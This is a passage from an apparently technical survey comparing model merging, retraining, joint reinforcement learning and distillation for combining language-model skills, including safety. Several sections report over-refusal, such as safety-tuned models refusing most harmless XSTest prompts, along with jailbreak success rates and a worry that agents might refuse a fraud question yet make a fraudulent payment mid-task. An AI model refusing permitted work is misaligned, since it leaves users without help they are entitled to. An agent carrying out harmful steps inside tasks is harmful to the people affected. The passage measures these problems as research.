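M is 1 for the weights it copies, typically 5% to 15% of each layer, and 0 for the rest. To choose them, the method turns each row of weights into a set of probabilities with the softmax function and measures the divergence D between the host's row and the donor's. It then scores each weight by

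|θ_donor − θ_host| × D

and copies those far above the median. Lin and colleagues present D as a measure of how the model's behaviour changes. But these probabilities come from the weights and not from the model's predictions. When the weights in a row are small, D is approximately half the variance of the differences between the two rows. The method therefore mostly selects large differences in rows that differ a lot, much as trimming does, but without any averaging afterwards. It needs no data, and the merge of the mathematics and science models solved 95.2% of the GSM8K problems.

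SCF-RKL was also used to merge a reasoning model with a safety-hardened one, both derived from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B. The merged model was safer than both parents on all seven safety tests, which included jailbreaks, and its average over 13 tests of reasoning, instruction following and safety was about three points above that of the better parent. This is encouraging evidence that safety can survive merging in a larger reasoning model. It is less clear that the result is due to SCF-RKL, because the merged model was compared only with its parents and not with models merged by other methods. None of the benchmarks was designed to test over-refusal.

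In a follow-up test, the researchers restored individual layers of the merged model to the host's weights. For most layers, this lowered the safety score, in some cases much more than in others. If safety is spread this widely, a method that repairs only a few layers could miss part of the damage. SafeMERGE, however, changes about half of the matrices it considers.

The closest evidence for agents that use tools comes from Farn and colleagues' API-call task, which measured whether the merged model wrote the right calls. The safety tests used harmful questions in plain text. Neither test would reveal an agent that refuses to explain how to commit fraud but makes a fraudulent payment when the request looks like a routine step in a longer job.

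### A safety expert that refuses too much

A study of models that read images shows why the missing over-refusal tests matter. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to handle images, on data they had filtered to remove unsafe material. The success rate of text attacks on the model still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Further training on safety data cut that rate to 0.7%, but the model then refused 73.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 19.6% before the safety training.

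They then averaged this safety expert with a second expert, trained on conversations about images, giving the safety expert 40% of the weight.

| Model | Accuracy on image tests | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation expert | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| Safety expert | 42.3% | 0.7% |
| Merged model | 61.7% | 0.5% |

The merge kept all of the safety and most of the skill. The safety expert's accuracy was low mainly because it scored 2.0% on one of the three image tests. Its scores on the other two fell by only three to five points. The merge may therefore have repaired mainly a narrow fault, such as answering in the wrong format, rather than a general loss of ability.

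The score used to choose the 40% weighting combined accuracy with attack success, but did not measure whether the model answered harmless questions that sound dangerous. Reducing the safety expert's influence may well have reduced over-refusal, but a merge that refused most of the questions in XSTest could have earned the same score.

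## Merging compared with retraining for supervised skills

A developer who has the data for every skill can train one model on all of it instead of merging. Whether merging is worth its losses depends on how the two approaches compare in skill, safety and cost.

### Three ways to add a skill

Suppose a developer has a general model, fine-tuned from a base model on a broad mixture of instructions, and wants to add a skill from a new set of examples. The developer can continue training the general model on the new examples, retrain from the base model on the old and new data together (joint training), or fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on the new examples and add its task vector to the general model.

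Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Merge to Learn*, compare the costs in training steps, each of which is one update on a batch of examples. If the general data takes G steps and the new data D, a single run costs D for continued training, G + D for retraining and D for merging. But the developer must also decide how strongly the new skill should count. With the first two methods, this means trying n different amounts of new data, which take D₁ to Dₙ steps:

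continued training: D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

retraining: nG + D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

merging: D

Merging still costs only D because the developer varies the merging coefficient, which requires no further training.

Over five attempts to add a science skill, continued training took 1,005 steps, retraining took 11,766 and merging took 479. Merging took about 4% of retraining's steps, but it used one training run while retraining used five. A fairer comparison is with a single retraining run on all the data, which would have taken about 2,630 steps. Merging took 18% of that. For a larger coding dataset, the equivalent figure is 36%.

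The saving grows when skills arrive one at a time, because each retraining run repeats the training for all earlier skills. Adding science, then safety, then coding would take about 10,150 steps with one retraining run per skill, compared with 2,219 to train the three experts. A developer who starts with no trained models saves much less because, according to He and colleagues, training several experts takes about as much computation as training one joint model. Choosing merging coefficients also takes time. In their benchmark, task arithmetic required testing 10 settings, and TIES and DARE required 30 each.

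### Adding three skills to Llama 2

Morrison and colleagues built their general model by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on about 275,000 instructions, after removing a science subset, a coding dataset and many refusals to leave room for improvement. They then trained experts on 61,349 tasks about scientific papers, 156,526 coding examples and 66,161 harmful prompts paired with refusals. To merge all three, they set each expert's coefficient to the size of its dataset divided by the size of the general dataset, which gives 0.22 for science, 0.57 for coding and 0.24 for safety.

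| Model | General | Science | Coding | Safety | Harmless look-alike prompts answered | Additional steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 99.2% | – |
| Continued training | 40.3 | 37.9 | 58.2 | 99.8 | 16.0% | 2,219 |
| Retraining | 50.1 | 39.2 | 57.9 | 95.0 | 37.2% | 4,732 |
| Merging | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 93.2% | 0 |

The zero for merging assumes that the experts already exist. Training them takes the same 2,219 steps as continued training. (The dataset sizes imply 4,371 steps for retraining, so the reported 4,732 may be a misprint.)

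Merging achieved 75% of retraining's improvement in safety and 38% of its improvement in coding, and it made the model slightly worse at science. Its lead over retraining in the general average is misleading because it comes mainly from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The score on that test rose from 48.3 to 65.9. Merging lowered the score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, from 44.8 to 37.8 and the score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 32.5 to 27.5, while retraining lowered neither.

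Interference from the other skills was not the main cause of the weak coding result. A merge with the coding expert alone scored 46.7, only slightly more than the three-skill merge. The best of five coefficients for coding raised this to about 50, still well below the roughly 57 that retraining reached with its best amount of coding data.

For science, by contrast, merging all three experts gave a score of 26.6, below the general model's 27.8. Merging only the science expert raised the score to 34.8, while merging only the safety and coding experts lowered it to 18.8. The science expert added 7 to 8 points with or without the other two, so its skill survived merging, but the other two reduced the general model's existing science ability by more than that. TIES and DARE did not solve the problem, with science scores of 28.0 and 24.7.

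### Newer comparisons

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, ran a similar comparison with newer data on a model based on OLMo 2 7B, adding mathematics, code, tool use and safety. They also tested mid-training, which continues pre-training on a large body of text from one field before fine-tuning. The overall score averages results for these four skills and for knowledge, reasoning and chat.

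| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Continued training | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Retraining | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Merging | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
| Retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
| Merging with mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |

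The results resemble those on Llama 2. Without mid-training, merging achieved 37% of retraining's improvement in mathematics, 42% in code and 66% in safety, and one skill again ended up below its starting level. The merged model scored 19.7 on tool use and had probably lost that skill altogether, since the almost useless merge of mid-trained experts got exactly the same score. The researchers merged by averaging weights, so a larger coefficient might have preserved more.

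Mid-training made retraining better but merging much worse. The researchers suggest that it moves the experts too far apart to average. Separate training was not itself the obstacle, because experts trained by the same recipes scored 46.7 when combined into a mixture of experts, which keeps several sets of feed-forward layers and uses a small router to choose between them. The researchers' own version of this design scored 49.1, above retraining without mid-training. But such a model is much larger than any one expert, and their version worked well only when at least four of its five experts were active.

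Merging looks better in *Multi-task Code LLMs* (Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues, 2026), which combined only two related skills, writing code and summarising it. The paper compared one model trained on the mixed data with four ways of merging two experts. The table gives the average change from the experts' own scores.

| Base model | Mixed data | Best merge | Worst merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | −1.3% | −7.1% | −27.6% |
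| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | −2.6% | −2.1% | −4.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | −0.2% | −0.0% | −3.6% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that mixing data works better for small models and merging works better for larger ones. Their claim about small models is well supported, and He and colleagues also found that merges kept more of the experts' skill in larger models. But at 7 billion parameters, the best merge beat mixing by less than half a point, and three of the four merging methods did worse than mixing on each model. The best method for the larger Qwen model, a variant of DARE called DELLA, was the worst for the smaller one, so a developer could not have known in advance which to use. Merging also saved no training here, because the two experts together were trained on the same examples as the joint model.

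### Over-refusal and the data behind it

In *Merge to Learn*, merging had its largest advantage over retraining in avoiding over-refusal. The merged model answered 93.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the retrained model answered 37.2%. The merged model also refused fewer of the harmful prompts, 86% against 100%. But its harm gap (the difference between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts) was 79 percentage points, compared with 37 for the retrained model and 68 for the general model. Merging therefore made the general model better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, as well as more willing to refuse.

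The safety data probably caused much of the retrained model's over-refusal, because none of its examples showed a helpful answer to a harmless prompt that sounded dangerous. Merging applied the refusal training at about a quarter of its strength, which may have been enough to make the merged model refuse clearly harmful prompts but not borderline ones.

When the safety data contained only refusals, using less of it in retraining did not give as good a compromise as merging. When Morrison and colleagues added safety alone, they tried five amounts of data and selected the model with the best balance between safety and over-refusal. The retrained model answered 59.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts and refused 99% of its harmful ones, while the merged model answered 92.8% and refused 89.5%.

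Better data seems to remove this advantage. The safety data in *Train Separately, Merge Together* included WildJailbreak, which contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The retrained model and the merged model (without mid-training) both answered 98.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless test prompts. The retrained model was much safer on harmful prompts, scoring 87.5 against the merged model's 70.6 on HarmBench and 92.3 against 72.7 on a set of jailbreaks. This is not a controlled test of the data, because the base model and the over-refusal test also changed, and the test prompts came from the same collection as some of the training examples. Still, developers who can retrain have good reason to add harmless look-alikes to their data before they try merging to reduce over-refusal.

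### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Preference training also learns from a fixed set of examples, and here merging did better. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) started from two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups, according to whether the preferences concerned helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a combination, and trained one expert on each group with direct preference optimisation. They then compared twelve existing merging methods and a new one, RESM, with three ways of training a single model on mixed data. The best of these three, Hummer, filters the data to reduce conflicts between the groups.

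RESM extends TSV-Merge. In each layer, it weights each expert according to that expert's unusually large changes and adjusts how many of the strongest patterns to keep.

In the table, helpfulness is an average over eight tests, mainly of knowledge, mathematics and code, and honesty is the share of answers without invented facts. The overall gain is the average percentage improvement in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where harmlessness is the mean of the two columns before it.

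| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe answers | Harmless prompts answered | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Llama 3, Hummer data mix | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Llama 3, plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% |
| Llama 3, TSV-Merge | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% |
| Llama 3, RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |
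| Mistral, original | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 | – |
| Mistral, Hummer data mix | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 1.5% |
| Mistral, plain average | 42.4 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 0.0% |
| Mistral, RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 3.4% |

For Llama 3, over three quarters of RESM's overall gain came from harmlessness. All of the harmlessness gain came from answering more harmless prompts, while the share of safe answers fell slightly. The original Llama model refused most of the harmless prompts in this test, so answering more of them was a real improvement, but a reader could easily mistake a 35% gain in "harmlessness" for a safer model. The data mix was better than RESM on helpfulness and safe answers. RESM's 2.6-point lead in honesty could be due to chance, since the test had only 500 prompts. The Mistral result is smaller but more balanced, because RESM beat the data mix on both safe answers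 and harmless prompts answered.

Most existing merging methods did not beat mixing. On each model, only three of the twelve had a higher overall gain than Hummer, and only TSV-Merge did so on both. Merging may have worked better here than for coding or tool use because the experts started from chat models that already had most of the skills, and preference training mainly adjusted how they answered.

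Yang and colleagues also compared merging with continued training, in which they trained Llama 3 on three of the groups in turn. Its honesty score rose from 53.5 to 56.0 after the first stage but ended at 53.2. Merging experts with RESM gave an honesty score of 54.5 and an overall gain of 14.6%, compared with 12.2% after the final stage of continued training. Plain averaging gained only 9.7%, so the advantage of merging again depended on the method.

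### When the old data is missing

Retraining requires the original data. The developers of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B released the models' weights but not their instruction data, so outsiders who want to add a skill must continue training or merge.

The evidence on whether to merge or continue training is mixed. On Llama 2, continued training on all three skills cut the score for open-ended answers from 74.2 to 37.0, while merging raised it slightly. On OLMo 2, continued training beat merging by 8.4 points overall, although merging kept more knowledge and chat ability. Continued training is therefore the better choice for developers who mainly want a strong new skill, but those who mainly want to protect an existing chat model may prefer to merge.

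Even some general data changes the comparison. In *Merge to Learn*, mixing an equal amount of general data into continued training on science improved the science score and greatly reduced the loss of general skills. The experts in *Train Separately, Merge Together* also needed general data. The mathematics expert scored 25.8 overall after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics alone, below the general model's 31.3. Adding general data raised its score to 36.8. Merging itself needs no old data, but training experts worth merging may require it. Morrison and colleagues leave open whether general data from another source would work as well as the original.

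Some developers cannot pool the new data either, because it is private or belongs to different organisations, but they may still be able to share experts. They cannot train jointly, so a merge that keeps 40% of a coding improvement can still be worthwhile if it does not damage the model's existing skills.

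## Merging compared with joint training for reinforcement-learned agents

With supervised skills, a developer who had all the data could usually get a better model by retraining than by merging. Reinforcement learning changes the comparison because experts trained this way lose less in a merge, as Ren and colleagues found, and because joint training is harder to run. Joint training is hardest for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a terminal.

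### The difficulty of joint reinforcement learning

For supervised joint training, a developer only has to mix files of examples. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model learns from attempts made with its current weights, so joint training requires every environment and reward to be available at once. A coding agent needs a sandbox that runs tests, a web agent needs live pages, and an agent that follows instructions needs a program that checks whether it did. Attempts also take much longer for some tasks than for others. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which compares merging with joint training, 400 training steps took 1,141 GPU hours for science questions and 6,404 for code.

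The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers, phones and games from screenshots. Its developers avoided large-scale joint training, which the report calls unstable and too expensive because the domains differ too much in possible actions, task length and the complexity of each attempt. Separate experts can train at different times and on different machines.

Joint training is still possible. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA trained on mathematics, code, structured output and tool use in a single run. According to the paper, this requires more complex infrastructure but reduces forgetting, because no domain is absent from training for long.

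### Reinforced Agent Merging

In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) present a method for merging agents trained with reinforcement learning. They argue that this training changes relatively few parameters, and that many of the parameters changed in one agent are unchanged in the others. Averaging three agents cuts such a change to a third of its size, even though there is no conflict to resolve. They call this signal dilution. To test the idea, they added only the changes unique to one agent to the base model. Performance improved on that agent's own tasks and barely declined on others. When they scaled the same changes down to a third, performance on the agent's tasks improved much less.

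The Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM) method counts a parameter as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001. It then applies one of three rules.

- If no agent changed the parameter, it keeps the base model's value.
- If one agent changed it, the merged model takes that agent's full change.
- If several agents changed it, the merged model takes the average of their changes.

A variant called RAM+ also enlarges each agent's unique changes, to compensate for what the agent loses through averaging elsewhere. It multiplies them by

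1 + r × min(ρ, α)

where ρ is the number of parameters that the agent shares with others divided by the number unique to it. The researchers set r = 0.1 and α = 2, so the multiplier is never above 1.2.

In the earlier four-parameter example, the task vectors are (0.4, −0.3, 0.02, 0.5) and (−0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.01). If changes below 0.05 are ignored, both experts change the first two parameters, only the second expert changes the third, and only the first changes the fourth. RAM gives (0.15, −0.25, 0.3, 0.5), and RAM+ raises the last two entries to 0.36 and 0.6. TIES differs from RAM only in the first parameter, where it keeps 0.4 instead of averaging. On real agents the two methods can differ more, because TIES keeps the same share of entries from every task vector. If that share is 20%, TIES discards real changes from an agent that changed half of its parameters. It also keeps negligible changes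 from an agent that changed 3%, and these dilute the other agents' updates.

Yuan and colleagues merged three public agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained for coding, tool use and long documents. Only the coding agent's changes were very sparse, at 3.2% of its parameters, compared with 46.2% for the tool agent and 54.3% for the long-document agent. The changes also overlapped more than the argument suggests. Only 6.3% of the parameters changed by the coding agent were unique to it, compared with 40.8% for the tool agent and 47.5% for the long-document agent. If each agent had changed the same number of parameters at random, these figures would have been about 25%, 44% and 52%, so the overlap was greater than chance. *To Mix or To Merge* also reports more overlap than chance among five other experts, with a Jaccard index of about 0.46 for each pair, compared with 0.18 for random sets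 of the same size. Dilution can still matter for the tool and long-document agents, which have many unique changes, but RAM protects very little of what the coding agent learned.

The table averages four test scores in each domain.

| Model | Coding | Tool use | Long documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 48.7 |
| Separate agents, each in its own domain | 40.7 | 73.6 | 78.9 | 64.4 |
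| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 | 58.3 |
| TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 66.5 |

RAM+ beat the separate agents in all three domains, but part of this lead is probably luck. Its largest gain over the tool agent, 12.5 points, amounts to three questions on a test that seems to have 24, since scores move in steps of about 4.2 points. The researchers also compared five values of r on these same tests, and the one they use for RAM+ scored best. On a wider set of tests in each domain, RAM+ scored 49.0 in coding, 77.5 in tool use and 77.6 on long documents, slightly below the separate agents' 50.9, 77.7 and 78.4. The best older merging methods scored 49.3, 76.9 and 75.2. RAM therefore kept nearly all of the agents' skill and had a small advantage over the older methods.

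Yuan and colleagues consider joint reinforcement learning impractical and did not train a joint model, so their results cannot show whether merging is a good substitute for it.

### On-policy distillation

Developers can also combine experts by further training. In on-policy distillation, one model, the student, learns to match the experts' predictions on text that the student itself writes. The student usually starts from the supervised model that the experts were trained from. It answers a prompt, and the expert for that domain, now acting as its teacher, computes how likely it would have been to choose each next token. Training then reduces

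the sum over all tokens of D(student, teacher)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated with the student's probabilities as the weights:

D = sum over possible tokens of p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)

If the student gives two possible tokens a probability of 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. It falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. Some developers save memory by looking only at the token that the student chose. This gives −0.59 for the first token and 1.61 for the second, which also averages 0.51 but is a noisier signal.

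Because the student learns from its own attempts, it gets guidance in the situations it will meet in use, including those that follow its own mistakes. Training on answers written by the experts would cover fewer of these situations. Unlike merging, distillation requires prompts and training computation. It does not need the rewards that joint reinforcement learning does, but an agent's tools must still run during the student's attempts. Distillation also avoids arithmetic on the experts' weights, so opposite signs and unequal lengths do not matter directly.

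### Five domains in one model

*To Mix or To Merge* compares all three approaches. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, on 14 million supervised examples. They then used GRPO to train five experts from this model, for mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use, with 400 steps each. They also trained a joint model on all five sets of prompts for 1,000 steps. The table gives the average over nine tests.

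| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 48.0 |
| Separate experts, each in its own domain | 60.2 |
| Plain average | 53.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.2 |
| TIES | 61.0 |
| On-policy distillation | 61.6 |
| Joint training | 61.2 |

(The paper's main table of results has a column headed "Merging", but its scores are those of the distilled model. The weight merges are in a separate table.)

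Plain averaging kept less than half of the experts' improvement, while TIES, distillation and joint training all did slightly better than the separate experts. One reason is that training in one domain could improve results in another. The mathematics expert scored 58.5 on a science test, above the science expert's 53.8. Merging the mathematics expert with the coding expert raised the score on one mathematics competition from 77.7 to 80.3. Training in the other four domains did not by itself improve tool use, but merging the tool expert with the coding expert raised the tool-use score from 59.1 to 62.3.

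Joint training took 10,051 GPU hours, 58.3% of the total for training the five experts and distilling them into one model. Merging the weights needs no distillation, and joint training took 64% of the GPU hours used for the experts alone. The researchers also merged experts trained for only 200 steps each, which matched the joint run in total steps. The merged model averaged 57.0, 4.15 points below the joint model. If GPU hours per step were constant, the five shorter runs took about 7,900 GPU hours, a fifth less than the joint run. That could explain some of the gap, but the result still favours joint training for a developer who has no experts yet.

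The joint model did much worse at checking its own reasoning. The researchers gave each model the reasoning behind its own answers, without the final answer, and asked whether that reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The joint model's judgements were right 58.1% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a weight merge, 81.0% for the distilled model and 83.3% for the supervised starting point. The gap was widest on instruction following, where the joint model was right 27.5% of the time and the merge 79.1%. Since the joint model followed about 94% of those instructions correctly, it must have rejected the reasoning behind most of its correct answers.

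This fault may be narrower than it seems. The prompt told the model to answer "insufficient" when in doubt, and the scoring also counted any reply without a readable verdict as "insufficient". A joint model that had become too strict, or had stopped giving verdicts in the required form, would score low even if it could still follow the reasoning. The researchers used only one wording of the prompt, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

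Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, repeated the comparison with the same five domains and two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. They merged by task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.6. The table shows averages over eight tests and scores on two tests where the approaches differed widely: IFBench, which measures instruction following, and the 2026 AIME mathematics competition.

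| Model | 4B: average | 4B: IFBench | 8B: average | 8B: AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.0 | 30.3 | 42.0 | 14.6 |
| Separate experts, each in its own domain | 63.9 | 49.0 | 53.8 | 39.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 63.7 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 43.3 |
| Joint training | 62.3 | 39.8 | 54.6 | 47.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 63.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 41.0 |

Merging did slightly better than joint training on the smaller model and slightly worse on the larger one. It did much worse in supervised fine-tuning, where it achieved only about 40% of retraining's improvement in mathematics and code. It probably helps that the updates in reinforcement learning are shorter and that the starting models had already had supervised training in every domain.

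Mathematics, science and code reinforce one another, and their task vectors point in somewhat similar directions. Merging and joint training both benefit from this, and sometimes beat the mathematics expert. Instruction following gets little help from the other domains, and both approaches lost about half of the smaller model's improvement on IFBench. The merging coefficient shrinks the instruction-following update, and nothing makes up for it. In joint training, only 19% of the prompts were about following instructions. Distillation kept most of the improvement because only the instruction-following expert supervised the instruction-following prompts.

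Wu and colleagues conclude that a distilled student cannot outperform its teachers on average, because its training rewards only imitation. The student in *To Mix or To Merge* outperformed its teachers by 1.4 points on average, so this limit does not always hold. A student trained by several experts may apply what it learns from one expert to another's domain.

In the study's comparison of computation, joint training took about 60% of what was needed to train the five experts. Distillation took less than 20%, but it required the experts to be trained first, so it used the most computation overall. Merging existing experts took minutes. With 32 attempts at each AIME problem, models from all three methods solved about as many problems as the base model, so the methods had mainly made a correct first answer more likely.

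### A small test on AppWorld

McClendon compared merging with joint training on longer agent tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps. An agent completes everyday digital tasks in these apps, and hidden tests check the outcome. McClendon used reinforcement learning to train LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B, with one expert for tasks of difficulty 1, one for difficulty 2, and a joint model for both. He then merged the two experts with TIES and with RAM+. Each model attempted the same 168 new tasks, and its partial score is the average share of a task's hidden tests that it passed.

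| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.6% | not reported |
| Difficulty-1 expert | 12.5% | 0.379 |
| Difficulty-2 expert | 13.7% | 0.523 |
| TIES | 14.3% | 0.446 |
| RAM+ | 15.5% | 0.459 |
| Joint training | 16.1% | 0.539 |

The joint model completed 27 tasks, including 14 that the RAM+ merge did not. The merge completed 26, including 13 that the joint model did not. The one-task difference is consistent with chance (p = 1.0), and the other comparisons between trained models were not significant either. McClendon concludes that merging matches joint training on this measure.

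The test found no difference between the merged and joint models, but it was too small to rule out a meaningful one. From the 27 tasks on which the two models disagreed, the 95% confidence interval for the joint model's lead runs from about −5 to +7 percentage points. A 7-point lead would be most of the 9.5 points that joint training gained over the base model. The test also could not distinguish the joint model from either expert alone, so it does not show that merging added anything. More than a third of the tasks were of difficulty 3, which almost no model could complete, so they contributed little information. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 700 tasks, and measuring how much the results vary between runs would take several training runs. McClendon acknowledges that he trained each model only once and that his result does not prove equivalence.

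The partial scores, unlike the completion rates, suggest that merging reduces ability. The joint model scored significantly higher than both merges (p = 0.005 against RAM+ and 0.001 against TIES), and so did the difficulty-2 expert. McClendon warns against concluding that merging reduces ability, because the merges completed slightly more tasks than that expert, but that difference was well within chance and does not really contradict the partial scores. The partial score was also the reward used in training, which makes it a natural measure of what the models learned. The merges scored close to 0.451, the mean of the two experts' scores, as if merging had averaged their competence instead of combining it. Although this is a single experiment, the partial scores are stronger evidence that merging reduces ability than the completion rates are that the models perform equally well.

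McClendon also measured the cosine between the two experts' task vectors. It was between 0.06 and 0.10, so the vectors were nearly perpendicular. To check that this was not an accident of using small adapters, he made two comparisons. The cosine was below 0.0001 for random adapters of the same shape and about 0.8 for two checkpoints of the same training run. The experts had therefore learned only a little in common.

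This explains why RAM+ and TIES performed similarly. The experts had adapters in the same layers and changed largely the same parameters, so RAM+ treated most parameters as shared and averaged them. The sign election in TIES, as described earlier, was close to arbitrary. The angle does not explain why merging would perform as well as joint training, because averaging perpendicular updates still halves both, even though they do not cancel. In the Gemma merges that Choudhary and colleagues studied, the grading and refusal updates were even closer to perpendicular, yet the merged models still lost the grading skill.

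### How developers combine their experts

Developers of released models have used both weight merging and distillation. UI-TARS-2 is a weighted average of experts for browsing, general computer use, games and other tools. Its developers write that the merged model performs almost as well as the best expert in each domain, but their account of the merge gives no scores to support this. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model for businesses, also describes a weighted average. Cohere chose each expert's share by manual search and found that SLERP and task vectors did not significantly improve the results. Giving an expert more weight usually improved performance in its own domain, but the losses in other domains were much harder to predict.

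The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging three experts, one each for locating items on a screen, using websites and using phones. TIES caused less performance loss than a weighted average, though the developers acknowledge that the merged model may do worse than the experts on some tasks. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's internal assistant, built by merging experts for instruction following, function calling and general requests with two rounds of SLERP. Its developers had also tried joint training on instruction following and function calling. They could not release just one of the experts because long training in a single domain had made each of them worse at general tasks.

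Several of the larger models released in 2026 use on-policy distillation instead. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes its use in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, where the developers could combine the teachers' signal with ordinary rewards. *To Mix or To Merge* lists MiMo-V2-Flash and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 as models whose developers favoured distillation over weight merging. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, then distilling them into one model, with more than ten teachers according to the survey. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach for a 250-billion-parameter model, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes it for seven experts.

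Distillation beat TIES by only 0.6 points on average in one study and lost slightly to task arithmetic in the other, so average scores do not explain developers' preference for it. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that developers value being able to change each teacher's influence during training. Another plausible reason is that distillation retained skills evenly in Wu and colleagues' study. A developer who has already paid for large reinforcement learning runs may also consider distillation a modest extra cost.

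The two methods can work together. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) merges the experts' weights only to give the student a better starting point, closer to its teachers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher, so that the student does not forget what it could already do.

The comparisons between merging, distillation and joint training test mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use, and none centres on refusal. A method could therefore match joint training on all of these tests and still weaken a model's safety behaviour. Some developers do include safety in what they combine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a 501-billion-parameter model distilled from two experts, one trained on reasoning and agent tasks and the other on conversation, helpfulness and safety.

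The student scored close to or above its teachers on most tests. In software engineering, it scored higher than the agent expert on SWE-Bench Pro (67.1 against 62.2) but lower on DeepSWE (40.2 against 43.4). The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

During distillation, only the alignment expert supervised safety prompts, and only the agent expert supervised coding and terminal tasks. The developers worried that the model's behaviour might then depend on which kind of prompt it seemed to be facing. They tested this by placing hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations, and the model reasoned about as well as before. But models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the alignment expert would. The test covered reasoning and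 style; the corresponding risk for safety is a harmful request that arrives during a coding or terminal task, where the model learned only from the agent expert.

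## Combining lessons from different deployments by merging

A company may run thousands of copies of one agent for different customers, and each copy meets problems that the others don't. If the copies could store what they learn in their weights, the company might merge them every week and give every customer the combined result. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, discussed a similar idea in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said an AI system could send out a copy of itself to learn something new, but he didn't know whether the copy could be "reincorporated into the original" or would have changed too much.

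Agents rarely learn this way today. S&P Global (2026) notes that most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights while in use. The proposal to merge what they learn depends on six premises:

1. The copies start from the same weights.
2. Each lesson is a small change to those weights.
3. The changes combine without loss.
4. Where lessons conflict, the merged model applies the right one in each place.
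5. The merged model is as safe as the original.
6. Merging costs less, or exposes less data, than retraining on everyone's pooled records.

### Starting weights and the size of lessons

All copies have the same weights at release, but this changes once some customers move to a newer version. Suppose the old weights are θ₀, the new version's weights are θ₀ + u, and a copy of the new version learns a lesson that changes its weights by τ. Subtracting θ₀ from this copy's weights gives u + τ, so adding ten such task vectors would apply the version change u ten times. To avoid this, the developer has to subtract the weights that each copy started from.

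How much a lesson changes a copy's weights depends on how the copy learns it. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights more than reinforcement learning did. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same for agents in *ACLArena*, with changes typically three to seven times as large. A copy that learns by imitating corrected transcripts may therefore dominate a merge with one that learns from rewards, even if its lesson is no more important.

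### A linear example

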